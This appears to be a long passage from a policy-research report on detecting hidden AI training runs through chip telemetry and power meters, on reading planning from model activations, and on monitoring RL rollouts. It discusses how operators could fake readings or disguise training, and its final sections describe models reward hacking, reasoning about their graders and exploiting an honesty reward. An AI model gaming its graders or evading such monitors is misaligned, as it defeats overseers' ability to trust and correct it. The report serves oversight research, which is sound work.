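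Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a detector for hidden training that uses nine counters Nvidia chips already supply, read once a second. The counters cover how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data passing in and out. Reading them doesn't noticeably slow the job, and doesn't reveal the model's weights, training data or code.

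Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. They split the readings into 30-second windows and summarised each window with 166 statistics, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. They then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to recognise windows that came from training.

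The classifier labeled 98.2% of the windows correctly. It flagged 98.9% of the training windows and 3.06% of the others. Five-second windows worked almost as well. With ordinary workloads, accuracy stayed above 99% even on a GPU model that the researchers had left out when building the classifier, so a regulator might not need new examples for every new chip.

A simpler test based on how busy a chip is would do much worse. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and 35% of them fell within training's usual range for arithmetic per byte of memory traffic. Processing a long prompt, for example, can keep a chip as busy as training does. The version of the classifier they recommend therefore separates training from inference by patterns over time rather than by absolute levels of power and memory.

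The experiments used at most eight GPUs in one machine, whereas a large training run uses thousands. They also left out services that answer many users at once. This matters for RL because producing thousands of rollouts at once is similar work.

### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp measured a single Nvidia H200 chip from outside by clamping a probe around its power cables. They recorded changes in the current 10 million times a second, for five seconds at a time. Their 930 recordings of undisguised work consisted of 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI tasks such as sorting numbers or copying memory. The recordings covered 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion weights.

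A random forest sorted the recordings into these three groups with 97% accuracy, even when they came from models that were not in its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. A slower probe may be enough, since accuracy was still about 95% when the researchers kept only 38,000 readings a second.

Every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update because the researchers adjusted the jobs to fit the five-second window. A monitor who sampled a slower job at random might miss the update. In the inference recordings, the models only read prompts and never generated text, which is the main work of a chip producing rollouts. Generation, like the optimizer update, is usually limited by memory speed, so the result doesn't show whether the probe could reliably tell the two apart.

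### Following a rhythm through a building's power

Kimpson and colleagues asked whether a verifier could detect training from the total power draw of a data centre. They had no measurements from a real data centre, so they simulated them. In half of the simulated traces, a large training run dominated the load, and in the other half, inference replaced that run. Both halves also contained several small training jobs, so the detector couldn't succeed just by detecting that some training was happening.

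The rhythm of a real run drifts in frequency because one slow chip holds up all the others, and heat or network congestion can slow the whole run for seconds or hours. A constant rhythm would be easy to find as a sharp peak at one frequency, but over five minutes the drift spreads the peak over a range of frequencies. A standard test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of the simulated runs without drift, but only 23% when the typical drift was 0.4 cycles per second.

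The researchers' tracker follows the drift with a method that engineers developed for sonar and physicists later used to search for gravitational waves. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. Within each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each. The score of the best path is:

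V = (1/N) × max over paths of [ Σ L(kⱼ) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

N is the number of frames, and kⱼ is the position, from 1 to 23, of the chosen frequency in frame j. L(kⱼ) is the natural logarithm of that frequency's strength divided by the median strength for the frame. The second sum subtracts one point for each position the path moves between frames.

Suppose a training rhythm is 20 times as strong as the median, so that L = ln 20 ≈ 3, and it drifts up by one position. A path that follows it gains 3 points and loses 1 for the move, while a path that stays put gains about 0, so the best path follows the rhythm. In a trace of inference, the strongest frequency in one frame is often far from the strongest in the next. A path that followed these peaks would lose most of its points to the jumps, and one that stayed put would gain little. One simulated trace of inference scored 0.73, below the threshold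 of about 0.91 that the researchers had set to keep false alarms at 1%.

For each frequency in each frame, the tracker keeps only the best path that ends there, then extends those paths to the next frame. This avoids trying all of the roughly 10⁴⁹ possible paths.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the tracker detected at least 96% of the training runs, even with the largest drift tested. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second. If each reading averaged over a full second, it would include both the high and low parts of a one-second cycle, and the rhythm would disappear. A meter that filters out fast changes before it samples would need about 3.4 readings a second.

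The training half of the simulation is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference half themselves and haven't checked it against a real data centre. The tracker also detects a rhythm whatever its cause. In a separate test with several classifiers, five simulated loads that involved no training were mistaken for training in at least 97% of traces. One was a chip's power controller switching up and down, and another was inference on requests that arrived at regular intervals. A company that processes documents in large, regular batches could therefore set off an alarm without training anything.

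| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Nine counters on the chip | Current in the chip's power cables | Power of a whole facility |
| Readings per second | 1 | 10 million | At least 2 |
| Evidence | 1,404 runs on up to eight chips | 930 recordings of one chip | Simulation |
| Result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy on unseen models | At least 96% detection with 1% false alarms |

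In all three studies, disguising training lowered detection in some cases and cost the operator extra compute.

### Whose readings to trust

The reliability of telemetry depends on who controls the software that reads it. A cloud provider is well placed to monitor a customer because it runs the underlying system and can read the counters itself. Telemetry is less reliable for a regulator or foreign verifier monitoring a data centre's owner, because the owner could report false readings.

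Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results assume the counters are genuine. To prevent the hardware's owner from faking the readings, they would want a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, a hardware signature on each reading, and a check that nobody had altered the monitoring software. They describe this as turning a machine-learning problem into a hardware-security problem. The hardware problem is at least as hard, and it overlaps with the problem of verifying training records.

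A verifier can own and seal an outside probe, but the one Gargiulo and Kulp used sits on the cables of a single GPU, and Reflection's RL run for Beam used about 10,500 GPUs. The verifier would need access to the inside of the servers and probably a permanent presence on the site. Owners would have good reason to object, because a probe fast enough to recognise training might also let someone steal the model. Other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure of a neural network, some of its weights and text that users had typed.

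A facility meter is much easier to install because it could clamp onto a supply cable. A few readings a second would presumably reveal little about a model, but the verifier would lose almost all the detail. The evidence that such a meter would work is also the weakest of the three because it comes from a simulation.

Having providers read their own chips' counters seems the best starting point for domestic rules, since the counters already exist and the evidence for them is fairly strong. The choice is harder for agreements between rival governments. A facility meter looks more practical than thousands of probes, but it first needs to be tested on a real data centre.

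### What an alarm means when training is rare

A classifier that is right 98% of the time can still produce mostly false alarms. In Rahman and Tajdari's collection, well over half of the runs were training. A cloud provider with many customers might find that only a small share of its work is. The table applies the classifier's error rates to 10,000 windows:

| Share of windows that are training | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
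|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |
| 5% | 495 | 291 | 63% |
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |

If 1% of 10,000 windows are training, the classifier flags 98.9% of them and 3.06% of the other 9,900, so only about a quarter of its alarms are true. If 5% are training, about 63% of its alarms are true. The classifier's error rates are the same in both cases, and only the proportion of training windows changes.

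A GPU that ran only inference for a day would produce 2,880 windows of 30 seconds and, at these rates, about 88 false alarms. A provider couldn't investigate each one, so it would either raise the threshold and miss more training, or combine many windows before deciding.

Kimpson and colleagues took the second approach and combined a full day of five-minute windows into one decision. Their test raised false alarms in 3 of 2,000 simulated facilities that had no large training run. If 1% of facilities had a large training run and the test detected all of them, about 87% of its alarms would be correct.

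Combining windows helps only if the errors differ from one window to the next. If a harmless job resembles training, it will probably do so in every window, so observing it for longer will make the monitor more confident in the wrong answer. A company with an unusual but lawful workload could therefore come under suspicion repeatedly. A sensible monitor would respond to an alarm by asking what the job was, and would keep a list of jobs already found to be harmless.

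### The workload that the studies left out

None of the 867 training runs in Rahman and Tajdari's collection is an RL run. The collection has 180 runs of ordinary supervised training, 224 in which several chips shared the work in one of two ways, 42 of a lightweight kind of fine-tuning, and 421 of disguised training. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three kinds of fine-tuning on fixed text. Kimpson and colleagues simulated large training runs and fine-tuning jobs, both with a regular cycle, but did not simulate a run that alternates between producing rollouts and learning from them.

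The omission matters because RL reverses one of the usual signs of training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) gives the average power per GPU at each stage of training the open model Olmo 3:

| Stage | Power per GPU |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on worked examples | 560–660 watts |
| Preference tuning | 272–361 watts |
| RL, chips producing rollouts | About 600 watts |
| RL, chips updating the model | 130–220 watts |

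The chips updating the model drew at most a third as much power as those producing rollouts. Training on a token takes more energy than generating it, but the chips updating the model spent much of their time waiting for new rollouts. A monitor who assumed that training always draws more power than inference would have picked out the wrong chips.

Ordinary cost-cutting can also change the power signal. In *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), researchers ran RL on 32 H100s and lowered the chips' clock speeds. Power fell in every phase, while the phases took about as long as before. A classifier calibrated on chips at full speed might therefore misread a run whose operator lowered clock speeds only to save on electricity.

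The proportion of time spent on training also varies widely. In some systems, the same chips produce rollouts and then update the model. *RollPacker* (2025) found that, in one such system with 32 GPUs, rollouts took about 70% of each step, grading took 5–13% and training took 21–23%. In *History Rhymes* (2025), rollouts took more than 95% of the time when the model could write 32,000 tokens or more in a response. Rollouts tend to take a larger share of the time in longer tasks, so training may be least visible in the runs most relevant to long-horizon planning.

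If training takes up 5% of a chip's time and the classifier flags the rest as often as it flags other inference, it would flag 0.05 × 98.9% + 0.95 × 3.06% ≈ 7.9% of the windows, compared with 3.06% for a chip that never trains. Over a day, that is about 226 alarms instead of 88. A monitor could notice the difference, provided that rollouts don't cause many more or fewer false alarms than the inference in the study did. Nobody has published the measurements needed to check this.

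When training and rollout generation run on separate chips, only the training chips run backward passes and optimizer updates. Existing classifiers might therefore recognise the training chips while they are busy.

### What a meter could infer about a run like Beam's

The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives peak sizes of 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for inference in Beam's RL campaign. At those sizes, about 82% of the chips were doing inference, much of it on long tasks in software engineering and other agentic work. Reflection changed the balance during the campaign but always used between 3.9 and 5.4 inference chips for each training chip, so the inference share stayed between 80% and 84%.

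The training chips' share of the electricity may have been smaller still. If Beam's chips had drawn power as Olmo 3's did, the training chips would have used 5–8% of the total, though this is only an illustration because Beam ran on different hardware. By contrast, the main training run in Kimpson and colleagues' standard simulation uses 90% of the power. Their tracker still found every run when they reduced that share to 20%, with smaller training jobs making up the rest. They didn't test it at 5%, or with thousands of inference chips in the background.

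A power meter on each rack could probably distinguish the training chips from the inference chips. The training chips would alternate between working and waiting, while the inference chips would stay close to full power. In the system that Kojic and colleagues describe for Mellum 2, the split between the two is fixed for the whole run, so a monitor would have plenty of time to notice it. The split would be harder to detect in Alibaba's system, which moves chips between the two roles.

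Regular weight transfers are a more specific sign of RL. Reflection sent new weights to the inference chips after every update, and each group of chips paused generation to check the new version before using it. An operator that only serves customers would rarely need to replace a model's weights. A network monitor who repeatedly saw around a terabyte move from the same group of chips to chips that were otherwise doing inference would have good evidence of a training loop.

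The transfers might also be visible in the power draw. In the Mellum 2 system, the inference chips reprocess all the text they are working on after each transfer. Processing existing text usually takes more power than generating new text, so each transfer should cause a brief rise in power across the whole group. Beam's chips reprocessed their text at different times, as each rollout reached its next turn, which would spread out the rise and make it less distinct.

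The tracker that Kimpson and colleagues built searches for cycles of 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but RL updates can be much slower. Reflection used 4,096 rollouts per update when it later merged its expert models. If the RL campaign used the same number, its 80 million rollouts over about four weeks would mean one update roughly every two minutes. The tracker might find shorter cycles within each update, or a verifier could adapt it to slower cycles, which would require longer frames and more observation time.

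A meter could also show how long a run lasted, which gives a rough upper limit on its compute. Beam's pretraining used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days. Those GPUs could have performed 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the maximum speed Reflection assumes, 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip. The actual figure was about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eighth of that, because the chips ran well below their maximum speed and lost time to failures and restarts. An observer who knew only the number of chips and the dates couldn't have told whether the pretraining run exceeded a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

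With all of these measurements, a monitor might correctly conclude that a company had run RL on 10,000 chips for a month, though the measurements would not show what the model had practised. The finding would still be valuable, especially if the company had denied the run, and would give a regulator a specific reason to demand the training records.

Task length is hard to infer from power draw. Half of Beam's rollouts finished within about 12 minutes, and roughly 2% took more than an hour. About one update in five included at least one rollout that had taken more than six hours. But about 110,000 rollouts ran at once, or 13 per inference chip, so each chip's power draw mixed short tasks with long ones. Even if a meter could isolate a six-hour rollout, the agent might have spent most of that time waiting for a slow program.

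Chip telemetry and power measurements might show some features of an agent's work. An agent that uses tools keeps returning to a growing record of what it has done, so its chips do more work processing text than those of a model that answers one question at a time. For much of Beam's run, the chips processed more new input tokens than they generated. A good classifier might learn to recognise this pattern as the work of agents, but customers' coding agents would produce it too, as would agents that only react to the latest error message.

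The settings that determine whether planning earns more reward leave even less of a trace. In the MONA experiments, for example, the two versions of the model differed only in how far back each reward counted. The chips would have done almost the same arithmetic at almost the same power for both, so a power meter could hardly have told them apart.

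## What a model's internal activations show

Differences in training that a power meter can't detect may still show in a model's activations. Someone with a copy of the model can record its activations and search them for information about what the model will do later. Researchers have found such information up to about 50 moves ahead in game-playing networks, but mostly only a few words ahead in language models.

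### Reading activations and replacing them

Suppose a language model receives the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and completes the couplet with "and hoped that dawn would end the night." It may have selected "night" before starting the second line, or only when it reached the end. *Where's the Plan?* uses two methods to test which happens in models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families.

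In the first method, probing, the researchers recorded each model's activations at the line break in 1,000 couplets and trained a probe to predict the rhyming word the model would later write. The probe scores every possible word by multiplying each activation by a learned weight and adding up the results. On 200 other couplets, probes at the line break did much better than probes a word or more into the second line, even though the later probes were closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3, the line break's advantage over the first word of the second line grew from 11 percentage points in the model with 1 billion weights to 38 in the model with 27 billion.

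A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. The activations at the line break draw on all the text before it, so they may contain the sound of "fright" even if the model ignores this copy and looks back at the word itself when it needs a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give a simpler example. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its output far in advance, but the model doesn't need a plan to produce it.

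Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. The researchers ran the model on the same line with "fear" in place of "fright" and saved its activations at the line break. They then ran the original line, substituting the saved activations at that one position. If the model uses those activations to choose its rhyme, the second line should rhyme with "fear", although the text still contains "fright".

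Only Gemma-3-27B responded this way. In its most sensitive layer, the substitution switched 63% of completions to the new rhyme. The other models, including one with 70 billion weights, almost never switched. Most of them switched when the researchers instead replaced the activations at the rhyme word. These models evidently took their rhyme from the first line, even when a probe could detect it at the line break.

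The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of lines, with 20 completions each, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. But the researchers traced the effect to five attention heads, components that copy information from one position in the text to another. Changing only what these heads passed from the rhyme word to the line break reproduced about 90% of the effect.

### Looking ahead in chess

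Planning is easier to study in games than in text because researchers know what a good plan looks like in a game. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. Leela normally searches through possible sequences of moves, but the researchers switched this off and studied only its neural network, which chooses a move after processing the board once. The network is a transformer, the design that language models use, and treats each of the 64 squares like a token.

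Researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate. The network only has to choose the knight move, but that move is good only because of the rook move two turns later.

For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched activations from the changed board into the original run, one square at a time. Patching the square where the third move would land typically divided the odds of the correct first move by about 6.5 in one layer, which would lower a 50% probability to 13%. Among the 61 squares without an obvious role, the most influential divided the odds by only about 1.7.

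A probe could also predict where the third move would land with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights. The random network is a control, because a powerful enough probe might solve the puzzle itself. Both probes had access to the same board, so the difference must come from what the network had learned.

Cruz (2025) extended this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead varies a lot between positions. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that seemed to require look-ahead, so their results don't show how often the network uses it in ordinary play.

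*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the network's learned preferences can override look-ahead when it chooses a move. A monitor who found a working look-ahead mechanism could therefore still predict the wrong action.

### Watching a plan emerge during training

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one stands on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game through RL. The network had no built-in simulator of the game or search procedure, so an inspector who read its design would have found no component for planning.

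Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them guide what it does. To look for such sequences, they trained probes to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off each square, if it ever did. For each prediction, a probe used only one layer's 32 activations for that square. Drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the routes changed before the agent acted on them. For example, the agent first planned to push a box through a corridor, then switched to a longer route because it couldn't have got behind the box to push it that way.

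The researchers could also use a probe's weights to change the plan. The probe gives each direction a score:

score = w · g

Here g is the list of 32 activations for the square, w is the list of learned weights for that direction, and the dot means multiplying them pair by pair and adding the results. Adding w to g raises the score, so the network should behave as if it had planned to go that way. Bush and colleagues tested this on 200 levels where the agent could take a short or a long path. They added the weights for "never" along the short path and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The agent then took the long path in 90–99% of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% when they added random numbers of similar size. Redirecting boxes worked less often, in 56–81% of attempts.

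Bush and colleagues also tracked how these plans developed during training, which is the closest existing case to monitoring a run for planning. They saved a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million steps of a 250-million-step run. For each checkpoint, they trained new probes and measured how accurately the probes could read the plans. They also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels and counted how many more it solved as a result. Standing still doesn't change the board, so it should help only an agent that can use the time to improve a plan.

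The two measures rose together. Until the probes could read the agent's plans well, the agent didn't reliably benefit from waiting. A monitor with access to the checkpoints could have used both measures, one internal and one behavioural, to see roughly when planning began. But the researchers already suspected what form the plans would take and could describe them with five possible answers per square, whereas a monitor of a language model would have no such list.

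In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a similar network and predicted its box movements up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. The benefit from waiting appeared within 70 million training steps, then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones. A monitor who tested only medium levels might have concluded that planning was fading.

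The network had also learned to give itself extra time to compute by walking in circles before a push it couldn't undo. It lost 0.1 points for each step and earned 10 for finishing a level, so a few wasted steps were worthwhile if they prevented an irreversible mistake. An agent that already pauses like this may gain less from a forced pause, which would make the behavioural measure understate its planning.

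The same study shows how misleading a successful probe can be. The researchers trained several probes on the network's activations, then altered the activations to change what each probe predicted and checked whether the agent's behaviour changed to match:

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy of prediction (F1, out of 100) | Behaviour changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| Direction each box will move | 86 | 49% |
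| Direction the agent will move | 72 | 7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74 | 6% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54 | 5% |

F1 penalises both misses and false alarms. The probe for the next box predicted well, but changing the activations it read hardly affected the agent. Bush and colleagues steered the agent's own path much more successfully, perhaps because they used simple handmade levels with two clear routes, while Taufeeque and colleagues made random changes on difficult levels.

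The two groups also interpret the planning differently. Because the network abandons plans that won't work, Bush and colleagues think it evaluates them. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it scores several plans and picks the best, although they have low confidence in this negative result. A later study of the mechanism, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found that the network extends routes forward from boxes and backward from targets. It can also send negative values back along a route, which erases the last few steps and lets an alternative emerge. For a monitor, this disagreement matters less than the shared finding that ordinary RL produced a network that acts on a plan dozens of steps long.

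### Planning a few words ahead

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey and colleagues studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained helper networks to represent the model's activations as a large set of "features". Most features are zero at any moment, and each tends to respond to one concept, such as rabbits.

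*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes the main experiment. The model had to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the first word. It normally ended the line with "like a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended with "a powerful habit".

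Hanna and Ameisen use this result to define latent planning, or planning that the model doesn't write down. It has two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write words that prepare for that word. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and this may cause it to write "Austin" two words later. But it would write "is" first, whatever the capital was called, so this is only forward planning.

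One study tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly with "an", the model has to anticipate "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". Accuracy on sentences that needed "an" rose with size, and only the largest model got more than 80% of them right.

Suppressing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. When a model had failed, multiplying these features by five often produced the right article, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. These medium-sized models therefore had parts of the planning mechanism but couldn't use it reliably. If such parts also form early in a training run, a monitor might see signs of planning in the activations before the behaviour changed. Hanna and Ameisen didn't test this, because they compared finished models of different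 sizes.

The models planned much less when writing couplets. They typically began the second line without preparing for a particular rhyme, then drew on the first line near the end. When the researchers altered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Although the models planned forward, they showed little sign of planning backward, since the words leading up to the rhyme suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

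Hanna and Ameisen suggest that RL might change this. During pretraining, a model that predicts the wrong word is still given the right one before it predicts the next, so failing to plan does little harm to its later predictions. In RL, the model learns from its own attempts and has to continue from its own mistakes, so it may face more pressure to plan. This is a hypothesis, but it gives a monitor another reason to compare checkpoints from before and after RL.

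### Telling planning from improvisation

Nainani and colleagues turned the rabbit experiment into a general test. To count as evidence of planning, a feature must first favour a specific word that the model will write later. Second, suppressing the feature at an earlier point must change the next word, change at least one word in between, and remove the later word from the output. If suppressing it has an effect only immediately before the model writes the word, the model counts as improvising.

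The researchers applied the test to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights. Asked to complete the carrot couplet, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit," but nothing in its activations met both criteria. It had improvised an acceptable rhyme, so someone reading only the poem couldn't have told its method from Claude's.

The researchers also gave the model 60 short programming tasks that it could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and the test was inconclusive for the other 36. The inconclusive cases included some where the supposedly planned word already appeared in the task, and others where suppressing a feature made the model write nonsense.

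In one planning case, the model had to write a program that sorted a list of pairs by their second value. Just before the model wrote a comma, a feature already favoured the "1" that it would write eight tokens later to select that value. When the feature was suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed. The comma was a small step towards a later goal because it allowed the program to specify how to sort.

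The comparison with an earlier version of the model is the most relevant to monitoring. The earlier version, which developers had not yet trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It already planned, but sometimes towards the wrong word. In one task, it planned towards both the correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign, and suppressing the minus sign led it to the right formula. Later training seems to have improved its choice of plan more than its ability to plan. A monitor who first examined the model after that training could have wrongly concluded that the training created the ability.

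The test is slow, and it works only after the model has finished writing, because researchers need to know which later words to look for. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so checking every feature at each of 100 tokens would take about 42 million tests. Nainani and colleagues first narrow the search to features that affect the next word. They think the method could be adapted to detect plans while the model is writing, but they haven't done this.

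### Paragraphs, paths and chains of reasoning

*Parascopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) looked for larger plans, covering a whole paragraph. The researchers took the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights, at the break between two paragraphs and inserted them into a fresh copy with an otherwise blank prompt. They then measured how similar the copy's text was to the original next paragraph. It scored 0.43, compared with 0.20 for unrelated text and 0.82 for a second attempt with the full context. A separate method that translated the activations into text scored 0.55. A model given the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50, so the activations contained roughly as much information as those five tokens.

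Pochinkov and colleagues tried to recover an outline of a whole document from the model's activations at the start of the text. They usually recovered the general subject but few details, and even the subject could have come from the prompt. They warn that a complex probe may use such correlations to produce a plan that the model doesn't have.

Results for written reasoning are similar. Xu and colleagues tested 12 kinds of task, and probes usually couldn't predict how long the model's reasoning would be. Two tasks seemed to be exceptions, but in one of them, counting digits, the reasoning grows with the number of digits in the question, so the probe could succeed without finding a plan. On easier questions, the early guesses that probes could read were less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have a "myopic" planning horizon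 and mostly work out one step at a time.

How far ahead a model plans may depend on the tasks it was trained on. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on different tasks and measured how much information a model's activations before it started writing shared with its activations at each later token. In an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth by the tenth token. In a task of finding a path through a network of points, it stayed high for later points. On the shorter paths, it was higher for the second intermediate point than for the first, as one might expect if the model worked backwards from the goal.

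These models also kept information about a correct path that they didn't choose. On short paths, they held 6.3 to 7.6 times as much information about it as about a false path, depending on how the researchers had trained them. On longer paths, the ratio was only 1.5 to 1.8. The researchers didn't alter the activations, so the measurements show only correlation. They still suggest that training on tasks that need look-ahead can teach a model to look ahead, so the tasks in a developer's records are useful evidence for deciding where to use a probe.

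### What evidence about long tasks would look like

None of these language-model studies followed an agent through hours of work. The planned "1" in the sorting program was eight tokens away, while an agent that builds a booking system over several hundred steps may write hundreds of thousands of tokens. Testing larger models on longer texts would not be enough to show how such an agent plans, because agents usually keep long plans in their written reasoning or in files.

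When the surrounding software summarises an agent's older work, the activations computed from the original text are lost. A plan that the agent formed on the first day is available on the fourth only if the text still records it or the model works it out again.

That doesn't rule out a hidden long-term plan. The weights stay the same throughout the job, so a model with a persistent goal might form the same unwritten intention each time it reads its notes. A monitor would then have to look for similar intentions at many separate moments rather than a single plan that lasts for days.

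Researchers could test for this using the booking agent's choice of time format. When the agent chooses, a probe might predict from its activations whether it is preparing for the calendar link that customers abroad will need. The probe would have to predict this more accurately than another model that read the same instructions and notes, since otherwise it might only be detecting a mention of foreign customers.

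The researchers would then need to patch the activations, for example by copying them from a run where the agent was preparing for the link into one where it wasn't. If they had found a plan, the agent should choose the other time format and change some of the steps leading to the link. To count as evidence about long tasks, the effect would have to last through at least one summary of the work. The probe also should not detect a plan in agents that only react to failed tests. The probes for persistence that Boddy and Joseph have proposed would need to pass similar checks.

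If such a probe worked, the researchers could apply it to checkpoints from an RL run, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban. A signal that grew as the model practised longer tasks would be much stronger evidence of planning than a single reading from the finished model. But the probe would detect planning in general, and most of the plans it found would be harmless, such as preparing for a calendar link. To find the agents that Cohen and colleagues worry about, a monitor would need to identify plans to avoid interruption.

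### A new detector for each model, and access to the weights

A probe reads particular activations in one model, so it generally won't work on another. For example, five attention heads carry the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, but the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models don't use the same strategy. Probes may also become outdated as training changes the weights. Bush and colleagues trained new probes for every checkpoint. A developer might save work by reusing a probe on neighbouring checkpoints, but would have to keep checking that it still worked.

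Some methods take far more resources than others. Activation patching required only a few pairs of prompts in the couplet study. Finding features requires helper networks, and *Where's the Plan?* compares the resources needed to train them to those needed for a second training run. Hanna and Ameisen had such networks for Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion weights, but not for the 32-billion version. They note that researchers outside the companies have rarely applied these methods to models with more than 8 billion weights. Beam has 501 billion weights.

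All these methods need access to the model's internal calculations, which usually only the developer has. A regulator would have to obtain the weights, or ask the developer to run agreed probes and report the results. It would then have to check that the developer had used the real checkpoints, which is as hard as checking any other training record.

A developer could also accidentally make a probe unreliable by penalising the model during training whenever the probe detected a plan, because the model might learn to plan in a way that the probe couldn't read. Keeping some probes out of training would reduce this risk. Even then, a probe that found nothing would be weak evidence that the model had no plan. As Pochinkov and colleagues point out, a negative result doesn't rule out a plan that the method can't decode.

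## What behaviour during training shows

Reinforcement learning produces a long written record of behaviour, because a model has to attempt tasks before it can be scored. A monitor can read these attempts, called rollouts, during the run, and can also copy a checkpoint and test it separately. Rollouts and tests can both cover hundreds of steps of an agent's work, whereas the studies of language models' activations mostly used short texts.

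### How a second model reads rollouts

A large training run produces far more rollouts than people can read, so developers have another language model read them. This monitor is given a description of a behaviour and the transcript of a rollout, and decides whether the behaviour occurred. The transcript can include the reasoning of the model being trained, as well as the commands it ran and their results. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts a March 2025 OpenAI study by Baker and colleagues in which monitors that could read a coding agent's reasoning caught reward hacking more effectively than monitors that saw only its actions and outputs.

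Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes such a review in detail. Anthropic sampled rollouts at every training step and used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to look for ones in which the new model got answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. Claude Opus 4.8 also judged whether the cheating had earned a reward. Two other classifiers flagged cases where the model misreported its own work or used credentials it should not have had. Anthropic set both to flag only clear cases.

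OpenAI looks for metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes this from oversight gaming, in which the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. Neither is the same as long-horizon planning, but a model with a long-term plan might do both to avoid interruption.

After a flag, a person often reads the transcript and decides whether the training environment is faulty. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It also found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training for longer.

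A developer can also discard part of a training run. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that never mentioned one, and adding many disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits.

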